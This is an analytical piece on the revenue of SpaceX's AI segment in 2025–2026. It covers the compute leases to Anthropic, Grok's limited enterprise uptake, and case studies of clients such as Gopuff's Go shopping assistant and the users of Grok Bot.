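The first-quarter figure below comes from Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), the second-quarter figures from SpaceX's August earnings call, and the figures for both third quarters from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

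| Quarter | AI segment revenue | What SpaceX disclosed about it |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $813 million | – |
| January–March 2026 | $818 million | Came before the large compute leases |
| April–June 2026 | $2.56 billion | $1.6 billion from new compute leases |
| July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | $538 million from advertising, $7.02 billion from everything else |

Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was almost the same as two quarters earlier, although xAI had launched its business plans and sent engineers to Shift4 in between. Advertising revenue often falls after Christmas, which may have hidden some growth in Grok, and Shift4's contract was too small to noticeably change the total. But corporate revenue had not surged by the time Bloomberg reported on the visits.

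SpaceX's AI revenue, excluding the new leases, was about $960 million in the second quarter, up 17% from the first (SpaceX, 2026). The company mentioned growth in subscriptions to Grok and X, and advertising rose 7%. The 17% increase is respectable for one quarter, but the revenue includes individuals' X subscriptions as well as companies' payments for Grok.

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said on the August call that companies' feedback on Grok 4.5 had been "very positive" and that token consumption had tripled after its release in July. She didn't give a starting figure or say how much of the increase came from businesses. A coding agent can use more tokens in an hour than an office worker's chatbot uses in a month, so a fairly small number of programmers could account for much of the increase.

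The segment's revenue then jumped to $7.56 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to new compute leases, the purchase of Cursor and wider adoption of Grok, but EconoTimes' account of the filing includes no dollar amount for any of the three. If Grok had been on course for the $2 billion Bloomberg expected in 2026, it would have averaged $500 million a quarter, or about 7% of the segment's third-quarter revenue.

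### How much of it Anthropic pays

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic at its Memphis data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The price was lower in May and June while the capacity came online. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about half of the AI segment's revenue.

That figure is inferred from the contract, not disclosed. The best check on it comes from the quarter before, when an unnamed "Customer B" provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) suggests that this customer was Anthropic. SpaceX's revenue that quarter was $7.8 billion, so Customer B paid about $1.5 billion. That would fit two months at a reduced price, and it is nearly all of the $1.6 billion that came from new leases.

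The third-quarter payment may have been higher than $3.75 billion, because the two companies kept enlarging the deal. In September, Anthropic reported in its filings that it could spend up to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). By November the limit was $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived in December, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). It can't have been paying that much all summer, because three months at that rate would exceed what the whole segment made.

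AI revenue rose by $5 billion between the second and third quarters, but Anthropic's payments at the original lease rate would have risen by only about $2.2 billion. Cursor belonged to SpaceX for the last seven weeks of the third quarter, so every $1 billion of its yearly sales would have added roughly $130 million. To fill the gap alone, Cursor would have needed sales of more than $20 billion a year, which is hard to believe of a company that sold for $60 billion. Most of the gap probably came from renting out more capacity. Google also signed a lease in June, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Google with Anthropic among the segment's sources of revenue.

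### A rival that is also the largest customer

Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). It is also one of the two companies whose clients xAI's engineers were trying to win. When Shift4's programmers use Claude, Anthropic may run it partly on SpaceX's computers. So SpaceX can make a little money from Shift4's coding even though Grok lost that part of the business.

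If a client like Shift4 pays xAI $5 million a year, SpaceX would need 3,000 such clients to match what Anthropic agreed to pay at the original rate. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic will pay more in one month than Bloomberg expected xAI to make in all of 2026.

SpaceX has to decide whether to rent out its chips or keep them for Grok. It told investors that the lease made money from unused capacity and that it could take the capacity back if needed. In May Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease, apparently because either side could leave after that, and wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", according to Cape Fear Advisors. Since then SpaceX has rented Anthropic more capacity, so it evidently had chips that Grok's customers didn't need, or thought it could earn more by renting them out. In August it said that new equipment was paying for itself in under a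 year, a return that few Grok contracts could match.

The totals are not guaranteed, because either side can end the two agreements with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors' charts show that the first could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Anthropic has a lot of other capacity on order, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the SpaceX agreements could end before the replacements arrive. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to keep the agreements for a while, even though its supplier is trying to take its clients.

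The lease is mildly reassuring for a company choosing a supplier. Because the segment no longer depends on Grok's sales, xAI can afford to keep improving Grok and to send out engineers whose visits cost more than they bring in. But SpaceX could also lose interest in selling Grok to companies without much harm to its revenue.

### Grok beside its rivals

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh. SpaceX's AI segment brought in about $1.8 billion over the same period, excluding the new leases but including all advertising on X. Anthropic's revenue was therefore at least nine times the segment's, and a much larger multiple of Grok's alone.

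Revenue differs from the share of businesses that use a product, and the available counts measure that share only roughly. Vantage's spending data, in which Grok 4.5 through Cursor had 3% in August, comes from companies that use Vantage to track their cloud bills. These companies probably employ many programmers, which favours Claude. The federal inventory, which lists three uses of xAI's technology, favours OpenAI because of Microsoft Copilot and mostly predates xAI's push for business clients.

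Neither source is representative of ordinary companies, and their biases run in different directions. Grok comes out far behind in both.

### Gopuff's shopping assistant

Gopuff, an American company that delivers groceries, snacks and household goods, is probably the best-documented corporate client xAI has gained since Shift4. In June 2026, Gopuff launched Go, a shopping assistant built on xAI's models. Rafael Ilishayev, Gopuff's co-chief executive, described the project in Bloomberg Technology's *Gopuff Chose xAI For Cost and Quality, Says Co-CEO* (2026), an interview broadcast on 11 June, about a week after the launch.

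Customers can talk to Go instead of searching for each product. They can also scroll through personalized suggestions, as they would videos on TikTok. If Go has enough information about a customer, it can fill the whole basket.

One customer told Go about a barbecue for six people. To help, an assistant has to list the items needed, work out quantities, and check what is in stock nearby. It might also take into account that the customer usually buys vegetarian sausages. Then it has to put the right products in the basket and change them if the customer says that two guests have cancelled. A language model can suggest burgers and buns without any special work, but it can't check Gopuff's stock until engineers connect it to the company's systems.

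The two companies spent 10 or 11 months building Go together, so they must have started around July or August 2025, before xAI's team arrived at Shift4 and before xAI sold a plan for businesses. The engineers were still involved after the launch, and Ilishayev said they had been in touch that morning. He didn't dispute an interviewer's suggestion that Gopuff had daily access to forward deployed engineers, but he didn't say how many there were or whether they worked in Gopuff's offices.

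If xAI had four engineers on the Gopuff project for all ten months at $400,000 a year each, the same staffing and pay assumed for a three-month visit, the work would have cost about $1.3 million. If xAI earned a 50% margin on Grok, Gopuff would have to spend nearly $2.7 million on it before xAI broke even. Gopuff would also find it hard to switch suppliers, because moving Go to another company's voice and image models could mean repeating much of the work.

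Ilishayev said Gopuff chose xAI for the quality of its voice and image models, its willingness to build the product jointly, and its price. He called xAI "the lowest cost provider". Asked whether Gopuff had compared xAI's costs with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, he said it had looked at "a lot of players", but he gave no prices and didn't name the others.

Price is a believable reason, because a delivery company makes little on each order. In October, xAI charged 8 cents a minute for its newest voice model, so a five-minute conversation would cost 40 cents. If that conversation led the customer to add $2 of snacks and Gopuff kept a quarter of that, or 50 cents, Gopuff would gain 10 cents. If the voice model cost 12 cents a minute, Gopuff would lose 10 cents. The price Gopuff actually pays is private and may be quite different.

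Data from X doesn't seem to have mattered much. An interviewer suggested that Go could use X data to identify a customer who was following a basketball game and offer them chicken wings. Ilishayev didn't discuss the idea and returned to voice, images and joint development. Gopuff already knows what its customers bought last week, which is probably a better guide to their next purchase than their activity on X.

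He said that in Go's first week customers were spending more per order and ordering more often, but he gave no numbers. The people who try a new assistant in its first week are often a shop's keenest customers. For example, if they spend $36 per order with Go and the average customer spends $30, Go appears to add $6, but if they were already spending $35, it added only $1. A week is also too short to measure how often people order, since many of them might shop only twice a month. Gopuff could measure Go's effect by offering it to a random half of its customers for a few months and comparing the two halves.

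Gopuff is also a somewhat less independent client than it seems in the interview. Valor Equity Partners, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, appears to be an investor in Gopuff. I know of no evidence that Valor arranged the partnership, and the product took ten months to build, so it was clearly more than a favor. But an introduction from a shared investor would help explain why Gopuff trusted xAI with the project in the summer of 2025, when xAI had hardly any corporate clients.

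### Legora, Supermicro and ServiceTitan

The other clients xAI has named since March mostly use Grok Bot. In September, SpaceXAI said "thousands of organizations" had adopted it since its August launch, and named three of them.

| Client | Its business | What it uses | Link to Musk's companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopuff | Delivers groceries and household goods | Grok's voice and image models, in Go | Valor appears to be an investor |
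| Legora | AI software for lawyers | Grok Bot | None known |
| Supermicro | Computer servers | Grok Bot | Has supplied servers for xAI's data centres |
| ServiceTitan | Software for plumbers, electricians and other trades | Grok Bot | None known |

xAI said these companies' teams used Grok Bot every day, mostly for work other than engineering. It then described bots that draft sales emails, find job candidates and watch spending on suppliers, without saying which client used which. Legora might have Grok Bot helping with legal research or only sending a recruiter's emails. One finance bot had found "tens of thousands of dollars" in savings, but xAI didn't say for whom.

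"Adopted" is also vague. It might include a company where one employee had set up a bot, and xAI was about to make the product free for two weeks to every company with an enterprise plan for Grok or Cursor. xAI's announcement sent companies that wanted to buy Grok Bot to a sales page on Cursor's website. This was presumably part of the "combined sales capability" with Cursor that Shotwell had told investors in August she looked forward to. Some of the thousands of organisations were therefore probably existing Cursor customers trying Grok Bot. None of the three named clients is known to have had a visit from xAI's engineers.

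Three of the four companies in the table are technology businesses. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom ultimately needs companies outside the technology industry to pay for it, according to EconoTimes. Shift4 processes payments and Gopuff sells groceries, so they are closer to the customers he described, but SpaceX's filing doesn't give the revenue the company earns from such customers.
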